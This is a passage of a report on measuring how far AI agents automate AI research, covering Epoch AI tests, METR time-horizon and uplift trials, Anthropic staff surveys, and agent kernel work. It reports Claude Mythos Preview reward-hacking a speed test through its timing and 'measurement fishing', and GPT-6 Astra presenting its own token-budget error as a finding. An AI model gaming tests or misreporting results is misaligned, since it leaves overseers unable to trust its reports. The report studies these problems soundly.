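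That doesn't mean the models could do two thirds of the work, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these submissions if a person had handed it in. The models may also have earned their marks on the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, too low, so the models couldn't return any answer in 22 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The conclusion was false, but an automatic check for crashes would not have caught the error because the code ran and the numbers were real.

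Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. This 17-point gap suggests that the index misses something that matters in this kind of work. In one partial success, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

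Hong found that, on research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Even if agents are cheap, this preference makes it harder for a company to make up for their failures by running a hundred of them on the same question and having another agent choose the best answer. That method works for a kernel, where a timer can rank the candidates, but works badly for a research plan if the choosing agent can't recognise the better one.

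Epoch AI's scores probably understate how fast automation is spreading, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing mastered tasks, the average score could stay flat for years while agents take over one task after another. The test also covers a single organisation, whose staff mostly study AI and don't train frontier models. Its tasks in planning, experiments and analysis resemble work at an AI company, but its graphic design work has little bearing on AI research.

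### Disputes over the time-horizon chart

METR's chart of horizons against release dates has been unusually influential for a benchmark. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. People widely share screenshots of the chart, often suggesting that models may soon replace much of the workforce. Most criticism of the chart is about whether the data can support such uses.

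Some criticism of METR's time horizons concerns the small number of tasks. The essay *How to game the METR plot* examines Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025 even though it succeeded at roughly 60 per cent of tasks that take people one to two hours. It had failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. Most of those six were cybersecurity puzzles, and AI companies may have been wary of training models in that skill because it can be dangerous. A company could also raise its models' horizons by training on a few kinds of puzzle. METR has enlarged its suite twice since then, which weakens the objection for short tasks, but the longest tasks are always the scarcest.

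Horizon estimates also depend on the statistical method, and more so as models come to solve most of the tasks in a suite. In a March note, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions METR's assumption that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each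 is a tenfold rise. Models passed through the flat region quickly mainly because the tasks there were of similar difficulty, so those early doublings are weaker evidence of acceleration or slowdown. Current models are far beyond that range, and it is unknown whether a similar flat region exists among tasks that take several days.

The times of the human testers are a further source of error, since METR treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, recalculated the results with several kinds of uncertainty included:

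| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Allow for random error in the human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3, up or down |

The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version. An error that makes all tasks seem twice as long doubles every model's horizon, which shifts the whole line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler names one error that would change the slope. If METR's stronger testers tended to take the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the chart would understate the growth in horizons. Checking this requires data that METR hasn't released.

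Someone watching the trend can tolerate an error in the level of the horizon, because a factor of 2.3 amounts to a little over four months of progress at METR's pace. The error is more serious for anyone who ties a rule to a particular horizon, since a measured 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62 hours.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a broader criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam converted models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into METR-style horizons at 80 per cent success, then compared them with horizons from tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google had given to agents. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's tasks and 41 times as long as those from Google's. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's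 horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

METR had already conceded much of this. It says on its page that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. It also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 33-fold gap is well within that range, so it is stronger evidence against reading the chart as a measure of real work than against METR's own claims.

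The size of the gap also depends on the success rate Naam chose. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks staff give them, so the gap is far smaller at a 50 per cent success rate. Agents seem to fail at real tasks for many reasons besides length, such as missing context or a vague request, which keeps success below 80 per cent even on short tasks. Naam answers several objections from readers, including that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies.

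How fast horizons on real work are growing matters more than how far they trail the chart. If they are 33 times shorter but double just as fast, they lag the chart by about a year and a half. If they grow much more slowly, the chart is a bad guide to when agents could take over research. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, which supports the first possibility, but only weakly, because those were also benchmarks. Naam's comparison of growth rates isn't strong evidence either, because it covers only four months at one company.

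METR has also defended the exponential shape of its trend. A straight line and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date, both fitted the data up to March 2025 much less well. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. That fairly describes the past, but the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential. METR notes that small changes in the data can greatly change estimates of where such a curve would level off.

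### What a test can say about research at a company

A good test result can come before companies change how they work, because evaluators can test a model before its release, while teams may need months to adapt. In one small example, Epoch AI's staff began to automate a charting task once a model could do it reliably. Repeated failures are also informative, because agents that can't plan a usable experiment when given the question are unlikely to run a research programme.

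But a 27-hour horizon can't be converted into a labour uplift, because it doesn't show how often researchers delegate tasks of that length or how long they then spend checking the results. An agent that succeeds half the time saves a lot of work if a test suite can reject its failures, but it may save none if a researcher has to read everything closely to find the mistake. Tests of agents working alone can also understate how useful the agents are, because they don't count failed work that a researcher could fix. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment failed by Epoch AI's standard, but a researcher who noticed the token budget could have raised it, rerun the experiment and kept most of the agent's work.

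Tests provide even less evidence of how well agents choose a research direction. Someone has already decided that the task is worth doing and defined success, and those decisions are some of the most consequential work at an AI company. METR's evaluation-design task comes closer to testing this, because the model has to decide what is worth measuring. But finding out whether a research direction succeeded would take so long that the models tested would already be out of use.

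Human baselines will become hard to collect even for checkable tasks. Three successful attempts at a 27-hour task take 81 hours of skilled work, so fifty such tasks would take one person about two years of full-time work, not counting attempts that people gave up on. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, the equivalent task in November 2027 will take a person 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. METR could rely more on experts' guesses about how long tasks take, but those guesses already make its estimates of the longest horizons uncertain.

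## Experiments and surveys on how much faster people work with agents

Tests of agents working alone leave out the researcher who chooses the task, reads the result and fixes it. To measure how much faster researchers work with agents, an experimenter can randomly assign the use of AI and compare the results. METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025. Its estimate of the effect is now out of date because models have improved so much. But the trial also showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed, which matters because many of the figures from inside AI companies are people's own estimates of how fast they work.

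### METR's 2025 trial

METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers picked coding tasks from their own to-do lists, split large ones into pieces of an hour or two, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks, so hard tasks were equally likely to fall in either group.

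Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected to save time, and afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20 per cent.

They also wrote more code when they could use AI. METR could compare work with and without AI access for ten developers, and Kwa reports that their completed changes had between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with access. Using Kwa's rough central figure of 1.8, code per hour rose by about half, even though tasks took longer. Anthropic calls its own eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

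The gap between how fast these developers felt they were working and how fast they actually worked matters because survey respondents have to make the same comparison, between work done with AI and an imagined day without it. The developers were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. But their error can't simply be subtracted from later survey results, because the corrected figure depends on whether the error is treated as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a company's staff report a fourfold speed-up, which means that AI saves them 75 per cent of their time. If they overestimate the saving by 40 percentage points, as the developers did, the true saving is 35 per cent and the speed-up is 1.5. Expressed as a ratio, the developers' error was to think they were working about one and a half times as fast as they really were, and dividing the reported speed-up by that ratio gives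 2.7.

METR knows of no other study that collected survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same quantity (METR, 2026). Kwa attributes part of the error to inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share. The trial is a good reason to distrust self-reports, but it doesn't establish how much to discount them.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results and explained why they didn't trust them. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new developers took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Neither result rules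 out that AI made no difference.

The larger problem was which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some others. Of those who did join, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

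Another participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. A developer might have one such task and ten others that take two hours each with or without AI. All eleven tasks would take 40 hours by hand and 22 with AI, a speed-up of 1.8. If the developer leaves out the long task, the other ten take 20 hours either way, and the experimenter finds no speed-up.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task once they learned they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. Some said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example with more tests or documentation in one.

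Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up was probably larger than their estimates, but they call their data very weak evidence of how much larger. The result does make it unlikely that AI still slowed these developers down as much as it had in early 2025.

METR considered several replacements for the design. More people might accept working without AI if the experiments were shorter and more intensive, perhaps with higher pay. Another option was to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This could remove some of the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect a real effect. A third option was to give everyone the same task.

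### A trial on machine-learning work

In a late 2026 pilot, METR gave every participant the same task. They had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, so this task is much closer to AI research than open-source maintenance is. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

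Participants didn't have to work without AI, and they couldn't hold back the tasks on which it helps most. In exchange, METR gave up the comparison most people want, between working with AI and working by hand. The 1.8 is the gain from replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5, so the full gain over working by hand also depends on how much Opus 4.6 helped. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 made them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made them three times as fast, Fable 5 made them 5.4 times as fast.

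The gain is probably smaller for research in general, much of which a program can't score automatically. Measuring the gain in hours can also magnify a small difference between models. People who optimise code often find the large improvements early and then progress slowly. If the Opus 4.6 group had nearly levelled off by the fifth hour, a group with a slightly better model could reach the same result in about half the time. Because METR limited active human work, a participant whose agent runs longer unattended might also do well on this measure without finishing any sooner.

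### Time savings estimated from transcripts

Coding agents leave a transcript of every session, so a researcher can estimate time savings without a trial. In METR (2026), Amy Deng tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced that January. One AI model shortened the transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced software engineer without AI would have needed for the same successful output, with instructions to ignore failed tasks, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. Deng estimated how long the staff had worked by counting the ten-minute periods in which they had typed at least one message.

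Dividing the first time by the second gave each person's savings factor, which ranged from about 1.5 to 13. Deng regards each factor as a soft upper bound on that person's true gain.

One reason is the AI judge. Deng compared its time estimates with 34 human ones and found that they were typically off by a factor of two or three, and usually too high. The judge tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also estimated how long a generic engineer would take, while METR's staff specialise in the work and would have done it faster. When Deng asked several of them at the end of the day how much Claude Code had sped them up, every answer was lower than the judge's estimate. Developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated their own gains, which suggests that the judge's estimates are too high, although METR's staff know about that trial and may have answered cautiously.

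The time count is also inaccurate. It leaves out time such as half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing, which inflates the savings factor, and it counts a single short message as ten minutes of work, which lowers the factor.

People also use coding agents mainly where they expect them to help, so the gain over a whole day is smaller than the gain on those tasks. In Deng's example, a researcher has a savings factor of four during four hours of coding, then spends four hours in meetings, which lowers the factor for the whole day to 2.5.

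The person with the highest savings factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's earlier trials had developers complete one task at a time, so those trials may not have measured the gains from running agents in parallel. But people may use the extra agents for their least important work. One staff member examined eight code changes and found that about three and a half would not have existed without AI. Those accounted for 47 per cent of the estimated time to make all eight by hand. If that person's savings factor was four and the extra work was worthless, the real gain would be a factor of 2.1.

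Epoch AI, which has also used AI judges to estimate engineers' effort, calls its results an upper bound for a similar reason. Without AI, engineers would have built less, or built something different, rather than spend months reproducing the same code.

### Counting work that nobody would have done by hand

The savings factor would still overstate the gain even if a judge knew exactly how long every task would have taken by hand. METR shows how much the possible answers can differ by making its example of the engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes more extreme. In this version, a document still takes an hour, but a code change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI.

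Before AI, the engineer produced four documents and 0.8 code changes a day. With AI, the engineer divides the day the same way and produces four of each. METR assumes for illustration that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, so the value rises from 1.79 to 4.

| What someone compares | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code change | 5 hours | 1 hour | 5 times |
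| All the work the engineer does now | 24 hours | 8 hours | 3 times |
| Value of a day's work | 1.79 | 4 | 2.2 times |
| All the work the engineer did before AI | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.7 times |

If a survey asks how long the day's work would have taken without AI, the engineer can truthfully answer three times as long. But the engineer would never have spent 20 hours on those four code changes, because most of them weren't worth five hours each. The company gets only 2.2 times as much value. Measuring only the sessions with the agent would show a fivefold gain.

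METR's researchers call a task that people take on only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Kwa has seen colleagues build a tool that diagrams the links between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Such work can be useful, but it isn't worth the many hours it would have taken by hand.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives the ordering of the last three rows from a model of a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. The ordering depends on workers knowing where AI helps them. If they misjudge this as badly as the developers in 2025 did, they may spend more time on tasks where AI slows them down, and the ordering may no longer hold.

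### Asking about value instead of speed

METR tested whether survey respondents can distinguish between the speed and the value of their work when asked to. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates for the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on the question. One question was how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

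METR had expected higher answers to the question about copies, because extra people help less than extra time. The answers were not clearly higher, so respondents may not have been thinking about these quantities precisely. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

METR asked one question about value for three dates. The median answer was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and, as a forecast, 2.5 for March 2027. March 2025 fell within METR's original trial, in which AI slowed developers down. The two groups of people were different, but the overlap in dates suggests that people are still optimistic when asked about value.

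METR also examined the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they knew how wrong such answers had been before, but notes that they may also do different work or be overcorrecting.

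### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has published more of these figures than the other large AI companies, though it has not measured the same thing each time:

| Date | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About August 2024 | Not stated | Productivity up 20% |
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Productivity up 50% |
| Early 2026 | 16 staff | Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher |
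| March 2026 | 130 staff | Median output up 4 times with Mythos Preview |
| By November 2026 | Informal reports | About 12 times with internal models |

In the 2025 survey, staff said they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) puts the share a year earlier at 28 per cent. Staff also said they would not otherwise have done 27 per cent of the work Claude helped with. These Cadillac tasks were therefore already common when the reported productivity gain was only 50 per cent.

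Opus 4.6 was too good for most of the tests Anthropic used to check whether a model could do research by itself, so the company's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR (2026) points out. METR's review found that the survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was problematic. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

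A few enthusiasts can also distort a survey's average. Wunan, on the forum LessWrong, quotes a system card (the report a company publishes with a new model) in which power users reported a median uplift of two but a mean above three, because some gave very large answers.

The fourfold figure from March 2026 came from a Slack poll. Anthropic thinks the real number is a bit lower, according to The Decoder. Redwood Research complained that almost nothing about the poll was public, including the question. A fourfold gain could mean a labour uplift of four, a company that is effectively four times as large, or current tasks that would take four times as long without AI. The first would be worth far more than the other two. METR suspects that respondents were thinking of how long their current tasks would take without AI.

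Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that the labour uplift was about 1.55 in the spring, or 1.75 for engineering alone. Kwa used code output to estimate an uplift of about 2.5 for the second quarter. Both figures are well below the staff's, and both rely heavily on judgement.

The twelvefold figure is harder to assess. Cotra mentioned it in November as something staff say informally about internal models, and gave no question wording, sample or date. Lorica reports that METR reviewed employee surveys and interviewed about 15 staff during its assessment of Anthropic that autumn. But METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The twelvefold figure roughly matches Cotra's own estimate of labour uplift, but that estimate is so uncertain that the match could be a coincidence.

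Between the last two figures, reported uplift tripled in about eight months, but METR's example suggests that this kind of answer becomes more exaggerated as agents improve. Suppose that Anthropic's staff divide their time as the engineer does, and report how much longer their current work would take by hand. They will say "four times" when AI makes coding seven times faster and their work 2.6 times as valuable, and "twelve times" when it makes coding 23 times faster and their work 4.8 times as valuable. The reported gain would have tripled, while the gain in value would have slightly less than doubled.

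### Trials without an AI-free control group

Researchers can now run a credible study with only a few people working without AI. They could give some participants the newest model and others an older one, as METR did in its pilot, and repeat this for each new model. Multiplying the speedups from these comparisons would give the total speedup since the first model. To compare this with working without AI, a few well-paid people could do short versions of the tasks by hand. Errors would also compound across the comparisons, so each one would have to be fairly precise.

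Precision is expensive when the models are close. If *r* is the true speed-up from one model to the next, and *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of people's completion times, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference needs about

participants per model = 16 × (*s* ÷ ln *r*)²

Suppose about one participant in six takes more than twice as long as the typical one, which makes *s* about 0.69. Detecting a speed-up of 1.8 then requires 22 people per model, and detecting one of 1.2 requires about 230. If each person works eight hours at METR's original rate of $150 an hour, pay comes to about $53,000 for the first trial and $550,000 for the second. A large AI company could easily afford either, but finding 460 qualified people for the second would not be easy.

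The tasks should also be larger than a single script. Deng recommends letting participants work on several issues at once, or on issues large enough to occupy several agents. An experimenter could give participants a week and a broad goal, such as making a small model better at math, and then have experts judge the results without knowing who used which model. The experts would give no credit for an unnecessary dashboard, even if it would have taken many hours to build by hand. But expert grading is slow, and a week per participant makes a large sample expensive.

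AI companies could run the most relevant trial by randomly choosing which teams get a new internal model first. Nobody would lose a tool they already use, and the teams would be doing their real work. The company would have to accept slower progress from some teams for a few weeks. Because teams share code and ideas, those without the new model would also benefit from it, so the measured gain would be smaller than the true one. Most companies have too few comparable teams to get a precise result from one release, but they could combine results from several releases.

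Surveys will remain useful between trials because they are cheap and cover all of a person's work. METR recommends that companies ask about value rather than speed, use larger samples, and question managers or staff who study productivity instead of relying on individual researchers. METR also wants to survey the same people again later to compare their predictions with what they then report. It suggests measuring how much people value AI by actually taking it away from some respondents for a month, with a probability they know in advance.

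Deng proposes using a randomised trial to test whether the savings factor estimated from transcripts predicts the uplift measured in the trial. If the ratio between the two stayed stable, a company could track its uplift weekly using transcripts it already has, and run occasional trials to check that the ratio still held.

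## Agents' recorded contributions to kernels, training infrastructure and experiments

Companies and outside researchers have documented individual pieces of work by agents, such as a faster kernel, a repaired cluster or a better training recipe. Estimates of how much faster people work with agents don't show what the agents produced, or whether it was needed to build the next model. The documented cases are also easier to check than survey answers, because somebody usually timed the code or counted the errors before and after. But companies tend to publish their successes, so most of the cases show agents near their best.

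### How an agent searches for a faster kernel

A chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory. So a kernel that multiplies two large tables of numbers cuts them into blocks, called tiles, that fit in a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. If the tiles are too small, the chip has to fetch the same numbers more often, and if they are too large, they don't fit. The best size depends on the chip and on the shapes of the tables.

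Agents are well suited to this search because a computer can score every attempt. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google built for TPUs, its own AI chips. The system starts from a slow but correct version of the kernel, writes tests based on it and freezes them so that the agents can't loosen them to make bad code pass. One agent plans an optimisation and another writes the code. The system compiles the code, returns any error messages for repair, and compares the output with that of the slow version. If the outputs match, it tries different tile sizes and records where the chip's time goes, and the planning agent uses that record in the next round. After five rounds, the system keeps the fastest correct kernel.

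Without feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a correct kernel for only ten of 50 tasks, despite making 100 independent attempts at each. With feedback, five parallel runs of the loop produced correct kernels for all 50 and beat Google's standard compiler on 34, with an average speed-up of 1.62. On the eight tasks that also had kernels written by human experts, the agents' kernels were 2.32 times as fast as the starting code and the experts' were 2.02 times as fast, making the agents' about 15 per cent faster. The tests allow numerical differences of roughly 1 per cent on most tasks and up to 10 per cent on some, so a company would still have to check that such errors don't build up over a long training run.

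Much of the difficulty seems to come from models' unfamiliarity with the hardware. In *JAXBench* (2026), which introduced those 50 tasks, giving models selected TPU documentation raised the share of correct attempts from 5.8 to 37.3 per cent. Meta had a similar problem with the chips it designed itself, which are absent from models' training data. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta's agents wrote correct kernels for all 480 tested combinations of operation and hardware, cut development time from weeks to hours, and made production workloads between 1.25 and 17 times as fast. Previously, when a kernel was missing, Meta had to run part of the computation on other machines, which added 10 to 20 milliseconds of delay. Agents that can make a new type of chip usable within hours could expand a company's supply of compute more than a slightly faster kernel would. But Meta's workloads select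 and rank content for users, so the gains don't show that agents sped up its development of language models.

### AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports the best-known early case. In the system it announced, also called AlphaEvolve, Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators run and score each new version, and a database stores the results so that later proposals can build on the best ones. Google used the system to improve the rule that chooses tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini's training code.

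Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe how they checked the result in the accompanying paper, *AlphaEvolve*. They collected the table shapes that the kernel's users needed, let the system optimise its rule on half of them, and tested the rule on the other half. The system could change only how the kernel divided up the work, not the arithmetic, so the kernel's answers stayed correct by design. The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the experts' rule, and Google put it into use, cutting Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

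These two figures reveal how much of the training time the kernel took up. If a kernel accounts for a share *f* of training time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

share of training time saved = *f* × (1 − 1/*s*)

With *s* = 1.23, the kernel's running time falls by 18.7 per cent. A total saving of 1 per cent therefore means that the kernel took up about 5 per cent of Gemini's training time (*f*). By Amdahl's law, applied here to chip time rather than researchers' time, even an infinitely fast version of the kernel could have cut training time by only about 5 per cent.

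A 1 per cent saving on a frontier training run is worth a lot of money but hardly changes when the next model arrives. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a 1 per cent improvement equals less than two days of progress. The saving in engineers' time may have been worth more. Google DeepMind's announcement says the search took days and replaced weeks of expert effort, while the paper says it replaced several months.

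AlphaEvolve's other contributions to Google's infrastructure are harder to relate to AI research. Its improved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources, but those machines do all of Google's work, not just AI training. It also sped up an attention kernel, which handles a central operation in language models, by about 32 per cent, but the model using that kernel was already serving users. It simplified an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU by removing unnecessary bits. Novikov and colleagues note that other design software independently found the same simplification later in the process, so Google would probably have made the improvement anyway.

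A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that previously took people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, but it says that Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. A frontier company that doubled the speed of its main training run would gain nearly four months of progress at the ninefold rate. But frontier companies employ specialists to remove this kind of waste, so agents probably have much less left to find there.

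The gains from better kernels are also limited. If a training run already uses 40 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed, perfect code could make it at most 2.5 times as fast. Agents could reach that limit sooner than people would, but any further speedup would have to come from better training methods or better chips.

### Anthropic's optimisation test

Anthropic reports much larger speedups on a test it runs on each new model. The model receives code that trains a small language model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The score is the original training time divided by the fastest time the model achieves. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic said the average score had risen from about 3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a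 score of 4.

The code that became 52 times as fast was therefore a small training script, not the code that trains Claude. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 adds that the training time depends on the test machine's general-purpose processor (CPU). Frontier training relies on thousands of specialised chips, so the test leaves out many of its difficulties. Anthropic warns against reading the score as a real-world training speed-up, because the score depends heavily on how much the starting code could be improved.

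Speed-ups on Anthropic's separate kernel test depend heavily on the starting code. The company equates a speed-up of 4 with one hour of skilled human work, 200 with eight hours and 300 with 40 hours. Mythos 5 reached 431, but a person could also make the starting code hundreds of times as fast. Its result was 1.4 times the 40-hour mark, which is still impressive and much closer in size to AlphaEvolve's gain of 1.23 on code that experts had already optimised.

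Scores on the training test are more useful for comparing models, provided that the conditions stay the same. They did not. In June 2026 Anthropic found that its test machines had used several types of CPU, so a model's score depended partly on which one it happened to get. Anthropic then reran the test on a single CPU configuration, with about 30 attempts per model:

| Model | Published speed-up | Speed-up when rerun |
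|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 35.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 30.1 | 30.8 |
| Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | None | 32.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 42.4 | 60.8 |
| Mythos 5 | None | 69.6 |

In the published figures, Opus 4.6 was 35 per cent ahead of Sonnet 4.6. On identical hardware it was behind, so its apparent lead came from the faulty test. The long-term trend remained, with a 15-fold rise from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview. (The 52 in the June report matches neither of the table's figures for Mythos Preview.) Opus 4.8 scored well below Opus 4.7, mainly because it tended to stop after one round of follow-up improvements, although its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. The score therefore also depends on how long a model keeps trying to improve its work.

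Models can also exploit a faulty test. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, reports that the model reward-hacked the training test by exploiting how it measured time. The summary also describes "measurement fishing", in which the model ran identical code about 160 times in search of a lucky result. If the times of identical runs typically vary by 3 per cent, the fastest of 160 will look about 8 per cent faster than the average. That hardly matters next to a 50-fold speed-up, but it is a third of the gain that AlphaEvolve found in Gemini's kernel. Companies therefore have to measure more carefully when the starting code is already close to its maximum speed.

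Measurement can also limit how quickly agents find faster kernels. In *CompoundingKernel*, Dumoulin (2026) ran more than a thousand agents at once and used checks outside the model to decide whether each kernel was correct. In November the resulting kernels ranked first on three public leaderboards for Nvidia's B200 chip and were on average 4.4 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline. Dumoulin found that the number of reliable measurements per hour limited progress, rather than the number of agents. A single fix to how the system restarted raised that rate 3.6-fold. This is a small example of a compute bottleneck, because every extra agent needs time on a chip to test whether its kernel is faster.

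### Diagnosing failures and fixing errors

Anthropic's June report describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude examined the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, reproduced the crash reliably, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, that estimate implies a speed-up of 8 to 12 times on this task.

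The check is strong because an engineer can see whether the jobs still crash, but the effect on AI research depends on how often such failures happen and how many chips they stop. Suppose a failure would have idled all of a company's research chips for two days, but an agent fixes it in two hours. The agent recovers about half a per cent of the year's experiment compute if this happens once a year, and about 6 per cent if it happens every month. The monthly figure is more than AlphaEvolve's kernel could have saved on Gemini's training even if the kernel had taken no time to run. Anthropic doesn't publish the figures needed for this calculation.

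In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models, by a factor of a thousand. The drop is good evidence that the fixes worked. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but that estimate is poor evidence of a gain in research speed. Anthropic gives the project as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it may have been worth much less than four years of a person's time. It is also unclear how much the fixes helped anyone who was training a model.

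Automated code review could prevent some failures. An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. But a retrospective test is easier than live review, and the estimate doesn't measure how many false alarms engineers would have had to read or whether they would have acted on the right warnings.

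Agents also monitor training runs, and OpenAI's agents succeed at this far more often than they do on their average task. Monitoring can be valuable even if it saves people little work, because an agent that notices a stalled run overnight can restart it hours before anybody wakes up. But an agent that stops a healthy run by mistake, or restarts a run from the wrong saved version, could waste more compute than it saves in months of monitoring.

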